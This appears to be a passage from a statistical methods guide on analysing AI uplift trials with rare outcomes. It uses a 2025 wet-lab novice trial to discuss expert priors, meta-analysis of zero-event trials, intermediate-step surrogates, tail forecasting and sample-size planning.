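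Earlier AI groups also go out of date faster than earlier control groups. According to METR, companies launched four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running, and Hong and colleagues gave participants access to new models as their chosen developers released them. Using an old model's results as a prior for a new model assumes that the new one is about equally helpful, which is what the trial is meant to test. METR also raises the idea of a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants as new models appeared. If each new model had its own randomly assigned controls, researchers would not have to rely on earlier control groups.

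### What an expert prior would have done to the 2025 trial

When no similar trial exists, researchers can ask experts to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people predicted for the 2025 trial before they knew its results. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

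| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. To use these predictions as a prior, an analyst has to decide how many participants the predictions should count as. If they count as 50 people per group, the prior for the control group has 6 successes and 44 failures, and the prior for the AI group has 13.5 successes and 36.5 failures. Adding the trial's real results gives the third row below.

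| Weight of the forecast | Control rate | AI rate | Probability that AI raised the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform priors) | 7.7% | 6.3% | 36% |
| 10 people per group | 7.2% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 50 people per group | 8.7% | 13.8% | 90% |
| 100 people per group | 9.7% | 17.5% | 99% |

In the trial, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. If the analysis had given the forecast the weight of 50 people per group, it would still have put the probability of uplift at 90%, and almost all of that confidence would have come from the forecast. The superforecasters' predictions would have distorted the result less, giving a probability of about 75% at the same weight.

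The forecast was much further off for the AI group than for the control group. If the true control rate had been the predicted 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%, so that prediction was a little high but not unreasonable. If the true rate with AI had been the predicted 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

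An analyst can reduce the risk of relying on an expert prior by giving the forecast a 50% weight and a uniform prior the other 50%, then updating the weights with the data. With the forecast counted as 50 people per group, the control group's results would raise the weight on its forecast from 50% to about 85%, while the AI group's results would cut the weight on its forecast to about 3%. The AI group's failed forecast would then have little influence on the answer. This works only when the data can contradict the forecast, and a small trial with no events contradicts very few forecasts of a low rate.

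Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, were also too optimistic. They planned its size on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. For the control group, they expected success rates of 53% at cell culture, 58.5% at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production. The observed rates were 55%, 18% and 12%, so their estimates were accurate for the first task but far too high for the other two, despite pilot tests and expert advice. They cite social science evidence that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, which is a reason to discount any expert prior that predicts a large effect.

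Parry and colleagues found that virology experts were the least accurate group and superforecasters the most accurate, but they caution that the groups were small and the comparison is noisy. Forecasts made after the trial may still be useful. After 65 of the forecasters saw the results, their median prediction for the AI group in a repeat with 2026 models was 7%, and the middle half of their predictions ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how uncertain each one was. The 2025 AI group's 95% interval was 2.0% to 12.6%, so a prior as narrow as the forecasters' range would imply far more precision than the trial provides.

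The surveyed forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen each other's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

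### Combining several trials

Meta-analysis combines the results of several trials by comparing each AI group with the control group from the same trial and then averaging those comparisons. This avoids assuming that everyone came from the same population. Methods differ in how they weight the trials, and the weighting matters most when events are rare.

The usual method of combining trials weights each one by the inverse of its variance, so more precise trials count for more. If a trial's table contains a zero, this method needs a continuity correction to calculate the trial's odds ratio and weight. Two older methods mostly avoid the need for a correction.

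The Mantel–Haenszel method adds up the parts of the odds ratio across trials before dividing:

odds ratio = Σ[x₁(n₀ − x₀)/N] / Σ[x₀(n₁ − x₁)/N]

where N is the number of people in each trial. A trial with no control events adds zero to the bottom line, which is harmless as long as another trial adds something.

The Peto method compares the number of events in the AI group with the number expected if AI made no difference. If a trial has k events in total, that expected number, E, is k × n₁/N. The combined odds ratio is

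exp[Σ(x₁ − E) / ΣV], where V = k(N − k)n₁n₀ / [N²(N − 1)]

In the invented trial, E is 1.51 and V is 0.74, so the odds ratio is exp(1.49/0.74), or about 7.5, without any correction.

The next table combines the 2025 trial with the invented one. It illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence about AI.

| Method | Combined odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance, with 0.5 added to the invented trial | 1.14 | 0.33 to 3.9 |
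| Mantel–Haenszel, no correction | 1.40 | 0.43 to 4.5 |
| Peto | 1.40 | 0.44 to 4.4 |

The correction gives the invented trial less than a fifth of the total weight, which pulls the combined estimate towards 1. An exact method avoids large-sample approximations by treating the total number of successes in each trial as fixed, as Fisher's test does. Here the exact method gives a one-sided P value of 0.39.

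In *Much ado about nothing* (2007), Bradburn and colleagues compared 12 methods on simulated trials with event rates from 0.1% to 10% without treatment and risk ratios from 1 down to 0.2. Deeks and colleagues summarise the findings. When the event rate was below 1%, the Peto method had the least bias and the most power, provided the groups were similar in size and the effect wasn't very large. Sweeting and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2004. At higher rates, the best methods were Mantel–Haenszel without a correction, logistic regression and an exact method. Inverse-variance methods did badly when events were rare, and Deeks and colleagues advise against them.

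Peto's method handles large effects poorly, which is a serious drawback for uplift trials. When the groups are equal, events are rare and every event is in the AI group, x₁ − E is half the number of events and V is about a quarter of that number. The odds ratio is then about e², or 7.4, whether the result is 3 against 0 or 30 against 0, so the estimate can't reach the tenfold increase that a safety team might be looking for. The 2025 trial's completion rates of 5–7% are also well above 1%, so Mantel–Haenszel without a correction is the better default for trials like it.

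With only a few trials, newer statistical models aren't necessarily better. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* reports simulations in which a random-effects analysis with a continuity correction did better than a generalised linear mixed model, a form of logistic regression that lets effects vary between trials. The mixed model needed many trials and more than about ten events. According to the same article, an arbitrary correction can reverse a result when the groups are very unequal. Slides from Cochrane show how much the choice of method can matter. For one set of trials, the odds ratio was 0.83 by Peto, 0.86 by Mantel–Haenszel and 1.06 by a random-effects version. A team should name its main method in advance and also show the results from other methods.

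### Trials with no events in either group

Most meta-analyses of ratios drop trials in which nobody in either group had an event. In the Peto formula, such a trial has k = 0, so x₁ − E and V are both zero and the trial doesn't affect the pooled estimate. Deeks and colleagues defend dropping these trials because they contain no information about the ratio. The larger group in such a trial has a lower upper bound on its rate, but they warn against taking this as evidence that its rate is lower, since the researchers chose the group sizes.

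*Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* argues for including trials with no events in either group, so that the analysis uses all the available data. In an extreme example about heparin and non-fatal blood clots in the lungs, including these trials made a statistically significant effect disappear. But this result relied on a continuity correction for the ratios, which added evidence of "no difference" that the trials themselves did not contain.

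The argument for including trials with no events is stronger for absolute uplift. The average risk difference across the 2025 trial and the invented trial is about 1.3 percentage points. Adding a third trial of the same size with no events in either group lowers it to 0.8. The lower average is warranted because a trial in which nobody succeeds with AI suggests that the uplift on its task is small in percentage points. Dropping that trial would exaggerate the expected number of extra successes across the three tasks.

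Bradburn and colleagues found that meta-analyses of risk differences have overly wide intervals and low power when events are rare. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* adds that the risk difference depends on how long a trial lasts, although it may be the only choice when no trial has any events. An eight-week trial and a five-hour one could therefore have different risk differences even if AI had the same relative effect in both.

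Deeks and colleagues recommend combining ratios, which tend to vary less between trials than risk differences do, and then converting the result into a risk difference for a stated base rate. The Mantel–Haenszel risk ratio for the 2025 and invented trials is 1.38. This means about 1.3 extra successes per hundred people at a base rate of 3.3%, but about four per ten thousand at 0.1%. Whichever measure an analysis uses, it should list the empty trials and their group sizes so readers can see how often nobody succeeded.

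### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia. No single trial had enough heart attacks to settle whether the drug was dangerous, so Nissen and Wolski (2007) combined 42 trials in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. Tanne's *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death* reports 15,560 patients on treatments that included rosiglitazone and 12,283 on other treatments. The 42 trials came from 116 candidates, according to *The Blow Up*, a later review of the dispute.

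Using the Peto method, Nissen and Wolski found an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98 and a P value of 0.03. *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance* (Kazi, 2007) gives an odds ratio of 1.64 for death from cardiovascular causes, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74 and a P value of 0.06. The estimated effect on deaths was larger but less certain, because there were only 61 deaths, compared with 158 heart attacks.

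About 0.6% of patients had a heart attack, according to a summary from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If we take this as the rate without the drug, an odds ratio of 1.43 means about 2.6 extra heart attacks per thousand patients, with an interval from almost none to about six. The effect sounds modest as a ratio and tiny as a difference, but it was important because so many people took the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration advised patients to talk to their doctors.

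The Peto method was a reasonable choice, since events were rarer than 1% and the effect was moderate, although the groups were not all the same size. It left out every trial with no events in either group. In the full set of 48 trials, 10 had no heart attacks and 25 had no cardiovascular deaths. Other statisticians reanalysed the data with different methods, some of which kept the trials without events. Their estimates differed only slightly, but the P value was so close to 0.05 that this was enough to change whether the result was significant.

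The precision of such an analysis depends much more on the number of events than on the number of patients. When groups are about equal and events are rare, V is roughly a quarter of the number of events. Nearly 28,000 patients and 158 heart attacks were only just enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.43. Nine people completed the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, so it would take about 18 such trials to record 158 successes. METR proposes about two trials a year, so this would take about nine years, and the combined estimate would mostly describe models no longer in use.

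## Using intermediate steps when the final outcome is rare

An intermediate outcome is a step towards the final task, and more participants reach it than complete the task itself. In the 2025 laboratory trial, only nine people completed the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, but participants recorded 279 successes across the trial's five separate tasks. The extra events make comparisons between the groups more precise, but these comparisons are about individual steps, while the safety question is about the whole sequence.

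### Testing each task separately

The simplest approach is to repeat the two-group comparison for each task. The counts below are calculated from the rates and group sizes that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided Fisher P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
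| DNA assembly | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |

The upper end of the interval is less than twice the lower end for cell culture, but 11 times the lower end for the full sequence.

None of the tasks showed significant uplift among all randomized participants. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests at the 5% level could produce at least one false positive up to 19% of the time. The strictest common correction divides 5% by four, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125,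 and the cell culture result doesn't meet it.

Hong and colleagues argue that no adjustment for multiple comparisons is needed because each task measures a different skill. That is reasonable if the reader cares only about one task, such as cell culture, but not if they are scanning the table for any sign of uplift.

Other results also suggest that AI helped with cell culture. The AI group took about six fewer days on average to succeed (P = 0.02), counting people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the trial. Its median number of attempts was three, compared with four in the control group. So the best evidence of uplift comes from the core task that most people could already do without AI.

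### Modelling how far people got

With a pass-or-fail outcome, someone who made one of the two required DNA constructs counts the same as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps to capture partial progress. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached every step except the final step of DNA assembly.

The 22 steps are not independent, because people who reach a late step have normally passed the earlier ones. The chance of a result at least this favourable to AI is therefore higher than the figure for 22 independent coin tosses, which is about 1 in 180,000. Suppose that, by luck, 70 people start a task in the AI group and 60 in the control group, and that two-thirds of the people at each step go on to the next in both groups. The AI group would then lead at every step even if AI made no difference.

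The count also depends on how finely researchers divide the tasks into steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the same trial, gives 16 of 17 steps. The 22 steps provide closer to four pieces of evidence than 22, all from the same 153 people.

Proportional-odds regression uses all the steps but counts each person only once per task, by the furthest step they reached. For each step k, the model is

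log odds of reaching step k or beyond = α_k + β × (1 with AI, 0 without)

α_k reflects how hard step k is to reach, and e^β is the odds ratio for getting further with AI. Hong and colleagues fitted a separate Bayesian model to each task. The posterior probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

These are probabilities that AI helped people make progress, not that it raised the completion rate. The model assumes the odds ratio is the same at every step of a task. For three of the tasks, readers can partly check this assumption by comparing an earlier step with final success.

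| Task and step | With AI (of 77) | Without AI (of 76) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture, first of three rounds of regrowth | 58 | 49 | 1.68 |
| Cell culture, success | 53 | 42 | 1.79 |
| DNA assembly, at least one acceptable construct | 22 | 18 | 1.29 |
| DNA assembly, success | 12 | 14 | 0.82 |
| RNA measurement, valid calibration | 14 | 7 | 2.19 |
| RNA measurement, success | 8 | 5 | 1.65 |

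The two odds ratios are similar for cell culture but point in opposite directions for DNA assembly. Fewer people completed DNA assembly with AI than without it, yet the regression gives at least an 81% probability of benefit because it combines seven steps, six of which favoured AI. The reversal at the final step may be chance, but a single odds ratio would hide it even if it were real. A report that uses this method should therefore show the raw counts for the final step beside the model's estimate.

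### Pooling the tasks in one model

A hierarchical model combines all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. In a simplified form:

log odds that person i succeeds at task t = α_t + (β + b_t) × (1 with AI, 0 without) + u_i

Here α_t reflects how easy the task is, β is AI's average effect, b_t is how much its effect on task t differs from that average, and u_i is the person's general skill. The model estimates how much b_t varies between tasks. Through partial pooling, a task's estimated effect moves towards the average if b_t varies little or the task has few events.

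Hong and colleagues chose among four models by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The chosen model scored −309, and the same model without individual skill scored −363 (closer to zero is better). Estimating AI's effects separately for each task, instead of pooling them across tasks, changed the score by only about two points. The data therefore strongly support differences between people but give little reason to prefer pooling.

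The chosen model gives two main results:

- For a "typical" task, AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.
- For the three core tasks together, the ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that it is above 1.

The observed ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, but the model's estimate is above 1 because it also uses data from tasks where the AI group did better. By a rough calculation from the counts, about a third of the information on AI's average effect comes from pipetting and RNA measurement, which are not part of the core sequence.

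The pooled analysis was also post hoc, devised after the team saw how few people had completed the tasks. It is a good source of hypotheses for the next trial, but it can't replace the outcome the team registered in advance. The "typical" task is a hypothetical one resembling the five in the trial, and five hand-picked tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies from task to task.

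Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift above 2.6 times per task is unlikely, but that limit doesn't apply to a whole project, because uplift can compound across tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of passing each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of passing all three by about 2.9. At the upper limit of 2.62 per task, it would multiply that chance by 18.

Active Site reports completion rates of 5% with AI and 7% without it, and shortly afterwards gives its best estimate of uplift as "between 0.69x and 2.4x". This range matches the hierarchical model's interval for the core sequence, but a reader could easily take it as the uncertainty around the two completion rates. The interval from the counts alone is 0.24 to 2.62.

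### Multiplying step probabilities

When nobody completes a whole sequence, it is tempting to multiply the success rates for its steps. Active Site describes the chance of completing the core sequence as "a product of the probability of success for each task". This is correct only if success at one task is unrelated to success at the others, or if each rate after the first is calculated among people who passed the earlier tasks. Multiplying the overall rates for the core tasks gives

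with AI: 53/77 × 12/77 × 14/77 = 1.95%

without AI: 42/76 × 14/76 × 9/76 = 1.21%

The observed completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% in the control group, which are 2.7 and 5.5 times as high as the products. The direction of the difference is also wrong, since the products imply a risk ratio of 1.6 for AI versus control, whereas the observed ratio was 0.79.

Written with conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given", the correct chain is

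P(all three) = P(culture) × P(virus | culture) × P(assembly | culture and virus)

Only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production, so everyone who produced virus had passed both tasks. The number of people who passed each task is therefore enough to calculate the success rate at each step.

| Link | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53/77 = 68.8% | 42/76 = 55.3% |
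| Virus production, given cell culture | 14/53 = 26.4% | 9/42 = 21.4% |
| DNA assembly, given the other two | 4/14 = 28.6% | 5/9 = 55.6% |
| All three | 4/77 = 5.2% | 5/76 = 6.6% |

The simple product is too low partly because it counts the cell culture barrier twice. The 9 of 76 control participants who produced virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so the virus production rate already accounts for that step. Removing the separate cell culture rate raises the product from 1.2% to 2.2% for the control group and from 2.0% to 2.8% for the AI group.

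The rest of the gap exists because the same people tended to succeed at different tasks. In the control group, 18% of participants succeeded at DNA assembly, compared with 56% of those who had produced virus. Aptitude was probably one reason, since participants who scored one standard deviation higher in nonverbal reasoning had nearly double the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Dropout also contributed. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, most failed all three core tasks and only four succeeded at cell culture.

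The AI group lost its lead at the last step, where 4 of its 14 remaining participants succeeded, compared with 5 of 9 in the control group. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the control group's favour about 20% of the time. Randomization also no longer ensures that the groups are comparable, because this step includes only people who had already passed two tasks, and AI may have affected who passed.

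Evaluators have also multiplied step probabilities when testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 test of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on a task with four milestones. The evaluators ran each model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone, and each model failed all 40 runs. Combining the four milestones gave a 97.5% upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. If the 40 failures had been attempts at the whole task, the exact upper limit at that level would have been 8.8%, about 240 times as high.

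That extra precision depends on assuming that the milestones are independent and that the prepared states are typical of those an agent would reach by itself. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can understate success on the full task, which is a more dangerous error for a safety claim than overstating it.

### When an early step can stand in for the final outcome

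A surrogate outcome is an intermediate result that researchers use in place of the final one. It is valid only if AI's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the final outcome. Two conditions together would guarantee this:

1. Nobody can complete the final task without passing the intermediate step.
2. Among people who pass the step, the chance of finishing is the same with and without AI.

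The first condition can fail even for a step that seems essential. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for virus production based on how many cells had taken up the DNA. In the AI group, 10 people met the milestone but 14 succeeded at the task, so at least four succeeded without meeting the milestone.

The second condition is harder to satisfy. Of the people who passed cell culture, 4 of 53 in the AI group (7.5%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 42 in the control group (11.9%). Of those who made at least one acceptable DNA construct, 12 of 22 in the AI group succeeded at assembly, compared with 14 of 18 in the control group. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither result supports assuming that early gains carry through to the end. Testing this properly would require several trials that measured both outcomes, to see whether trials with larger gains on the step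 also had larger gains in completion.

AI can help at every step and still barely change the final success rate if it mainly helps people who would fail anyway. Suppose 20% of people have a 50% chance of passing each of three steps, the other 80% have a 5% chance, and AI doubles the weaker group's chance at each step but doesn't help the stronger group. If the steps are independent within each group, the share of people who pass all three rises only from about 2.5% to 2.6%.

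| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of passing each step | 14% | 18% | 1.29 |
| Simple product of the three averages | 0.27% | 0.58% | 2.13 |
| True chance of passing all three | 2.51% | 2.58% | 1.03 |

In this example, AI raises the pass rate at every step, but the true completion rate rises by only 3% because almost everyone who finishes belongs to the stronger group. Multiplying the average pass rates would incorrectly suggest that AI doubles the completion rate.

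AI might also make people faster without making more of them succeed. In the 2025 trial, the two groups took almost the same average time to complete the core sequence, even though the AI group was six days ahead in cell culture. AI users submitted their first requests for DNA assembly materials sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group. If the main obstacle comes late in a project, reaching it sooner may not help anyone get past it.

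The counterargument is that eight weeks is an arbitrary deadline. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, so faster progress could lead to more people finishing in a longer trial. The step-by-step results are a good reason to test this, but they don't show that more people would finish.

Researchers can use an intermediate step to put an upper bound on the completion rate without making most of these assumptions. The chance of completing a sequence can't exceed the chance of passing any step it requires, so an upper bound for a required step also applies to the whole sequence. If almost nobody in a trial can pass an early required step with AI, that result puts a low upper bound on the completion rate with AI, even if the trial didn't measure completion.

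### Correct materials, unworkable approach

Intermediate steps can also be harder to measure than final success. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, reanalyses the AI group's attempts at DNA assembly. Of the 77 people, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so it looked as if AI had got most people to the right starting point and they had then failed at the hands-on work.

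Many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments at once, only some of which were correct, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. In that attempt, 27 people had used the wrong fragments, four had used the right fragments with the wrong method, and only 29 had used an approach that could have worked.

| Definition of the step | Passed the step | Succeeded after passing it |
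|---|---|---|
| Requested the correct materials | 56 of 77 (73%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Used a workable approach | 29 of 77 (38%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The rates in each row multiply to the same final success rate of 12 in 77, but the likely explanation for it depends on which definition is used. With the first, most of the difficulty seems to lie in manual skill. With the second, choosing an approach was at least as large an obstacle, partly because the AI models gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so they think a future trial could find greater uplift.

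If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate could be as high as 41%, but acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway for a different reason. The counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people without AI chose a workable approach more or less often.

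Hong and colleagues compared 22 steps, including requesting the correct materials for DNA assembly. If people in one group tended to request more fragments at a time, that group could have scored higher on this step without understanding the task any better. The final outcome didn't have this problem, because it depended on the DNA sequence of the finished product. Researchers can reduce the risk by defining each step by what participants did and checking a sample of records from both groups, without knowing which group each record came from.

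### Mechanisms before significance

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also recorded progress through a sequence of steps. Five people used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone, to work on a three-day protocol. Romero-Severson and colleagues allowed two attempts, and the table shows results from the first.

| Stage | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
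| Day 2, given day 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Day 3, given days 1 and 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| All three days | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Most of the difference arose on day 2, when participants had to grow the bacteria and switch on protein production. But if AI had no effect, the AI group would still have at least three of the four successes by chance about 26% of the time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure for a formal test to be useful. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and how people interact with the AI system, to learn how uplift happens. While developing their study, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed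 to go away when they switched to the text-based o1 model, although participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

This kind of observation can suggest safeguards, such as having a model refuse to explain how to operate particular equipment. Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose using large uplift studies to find where AI helps, then building cheaper automated tests for those points and repeating the tests on each new model.

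The main objection is that observing a mechanism doesn't show how much it matters. A study of ten people can document a misleading instruction, but it can't reliably show whether such instructions changed how many people succeeded. A developer's decision about whether to release a model depends on the size of the effect, even if, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, regulators and designers don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer.

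They also accept that a larger study is more likely to capture important interactions, all else being equal. As a rough guide, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group for a threat actor with a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, because they reason that researchers want to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if the event rate were 1%, a group of 100 would record no events about 37% of the time.

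For small pilots, their advice is still sound, because a test with five people per group would detect only very large effects. A larger trial can serve both aims. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis identified a specific mechanism from the transcripts and notebooks of a trial that also had a registered comparison between groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing a protocol into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This keeps the later comparisons from shrinking to a handful of people and preserves the benefit of randomization. The drawback, as with AI agents that start from a prepared state, is that segment results measure how people perform when someone else has done the earlier work correctly. Multiplying them doesn't give the success rate for people working alone from start to finish.

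### Why trials can't extrapolate from the tail

Researchers who study rare outputs from AI models have another way to estimate events they haven't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. Each query therefore has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, even if every answer so far has been harmless. They convert this probability into a score:

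ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues use a sample of queries to predict the worst query in a much larger set. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses estimates for individual queries to forecast the risk from untested queries.

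The method needs a probability for every query, which researchers can get by sampling many answers or from the model's calculations. A participant in an uplift trial provides only one pass or fail. To estimate that person's probability of success, researchers would have to repeat the eight weeks many times, with the participant remembering nothing from previous attempts. The control group in the 2025 trial had 71 failures and five successes, and these pass-or-fail results have no tail to fit a line to.

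The trial also has far too few people. The ten highest scores among 1,000 queries are the top 1%, but the ten best participants in a group of 76 are the top 13%. Getting ten people from the top 1% would take about 1,000 people per group. Jones and colleagues warn that even their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are sampled, because the forecasts rely on only ten points.

Scoring participants by the number of steps they completed wouldn't solve this. DNA assembly had seven steps, and 14 control participants tied for the top score. The spacing between steps is also arbitrary, so numbering them differently would change the slope of the line and the forecast. A rubric with more marks would produce fewer ties, but its spacing would still be arbitrary.

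A correct chain of conditional probabilities can also estimate very rare model outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a series of rising score levels to estimate probabilities between about one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. In principle, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six levels, with a one-in-ten chance of reaching each level from the one before. This works because a computer can generate new samples at every level. A trial with a fixed control group of 76 people would have about eight left after the first level and probably one or none after the second.

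## Designing a trial when few events are expected

Analysis cannot add successes to a trial that ended with very few, so what the trial can show depends largely on decisions researchers make beforehand: how many people to recruit, how to split them between the groups, what task to set and what the control group may use.

### How many people a trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

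n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The two z values depend on the error rates the team will accept. A one-sided test at the 5% level gives z_α = 1.645, and 90% power gives z_β = 1.282, so the first term is 8.56. The term in square brackets measures how much the two observed rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the true difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

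For the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The formula gives 73 people per group. The team calculated about 75, which matches a version of the formula that uses the average of the two rates to set the test's threshold. They aimed for 160 participants in total to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153.

The team calculated the 18.8% from its expected success rates for the three core tasks and an assumed correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production. If the tasks had been independent, the same rates would have implied 13.0% without AI and 31.2% with it, and the formula would have given 85 people per group. The assumed correlation therefore mattered much less than the overestimated success rates at DNA assembly and virus production.

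| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People per group | Expected successes (without AI, with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 73 | 14, 29 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | 88 | 6, 19 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 346 | 23, 46 |
| 1% | 3% | 835 | 8, 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 8,542 | 9, 26 |

The rows that start at 6.6% use the control rate observed in the 2025 trial. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. Detecting that increase from 6.6% takes 88 people per group, but detecting a doubling takes 346. A low control rate reduces chance variation, which makes a given difference in percentage points easier to detect, but it makes a given ratio harder to detect.

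When success is rare in both groups, researchers can rearrange the formula to give the total number of successes they need. If the true risk ratio is R,

successes needed ≈ 8.56 × [(R + 1) / (R − 1)]²

This comes to about 77 successes for a doubling, 34 for a tripling and 13 for a tenfold increase, though the approximation is rough when the numbers are this small. The base rate isn't in the formula and affects only how many people the team must recruit to get that many successes.

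If nobody can succeed without AI, the ratio of success rates is infinite, so it is more useful to base the sample size on the number of successes needed in the AI group. With equal groups and no successes in the control group, five successes in the AI group are enough for significance at the one-sided 5% level under Fisher's exact test. If the expected number of successes is eight, the chance of seeing at least five is about 90%. The AI group therefore needs about 8/p₁ people, where p₁ is the success rate with AI. That is 160 people if 5% succeed with AI, and 800 if 1% do.

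Two adjustments usually raise these sample sizes. Fisher's test is more conservative than the z-test behind the formula, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement from 75 to 84 people per group in the first row of the table, and to about 935 for a rise from 1% to 3%. Counting dropouts as failures also lowers the success rates. With the 2025 trial's dropout rate of about 16%, the assumed rates fall from 18.8% to 15.7% and from 40.4% to 33.8%, and the formula gives 94 people per group instead of 73.

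### Power calculated after a trial

After the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated from the control group's observed success rate that they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. These figures are probably for a less conservative test than the one they used. With Fisher's test and a control rate of 5 in 76, the power is about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3.

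Many statisticians object to calculating power after a trial, mainly when it is the power to detect the effect that the trial observed. The P value determines this power, so reporting it adds no information. For a one-sided z-test, a P value of 0.05 always corresponds to 50% power, and a higher P value means lower power. In the 2025 trial, fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, so the power to detect the observed effect as uplift was about 2%.

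Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing the odds ratios themselves. But they still estimated the base rate from five successes, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 2.8% to 14.5%. A z-test would have about 41% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 at the lower rate and 88% at the higher rate, so the 73% figure is very uncertain.

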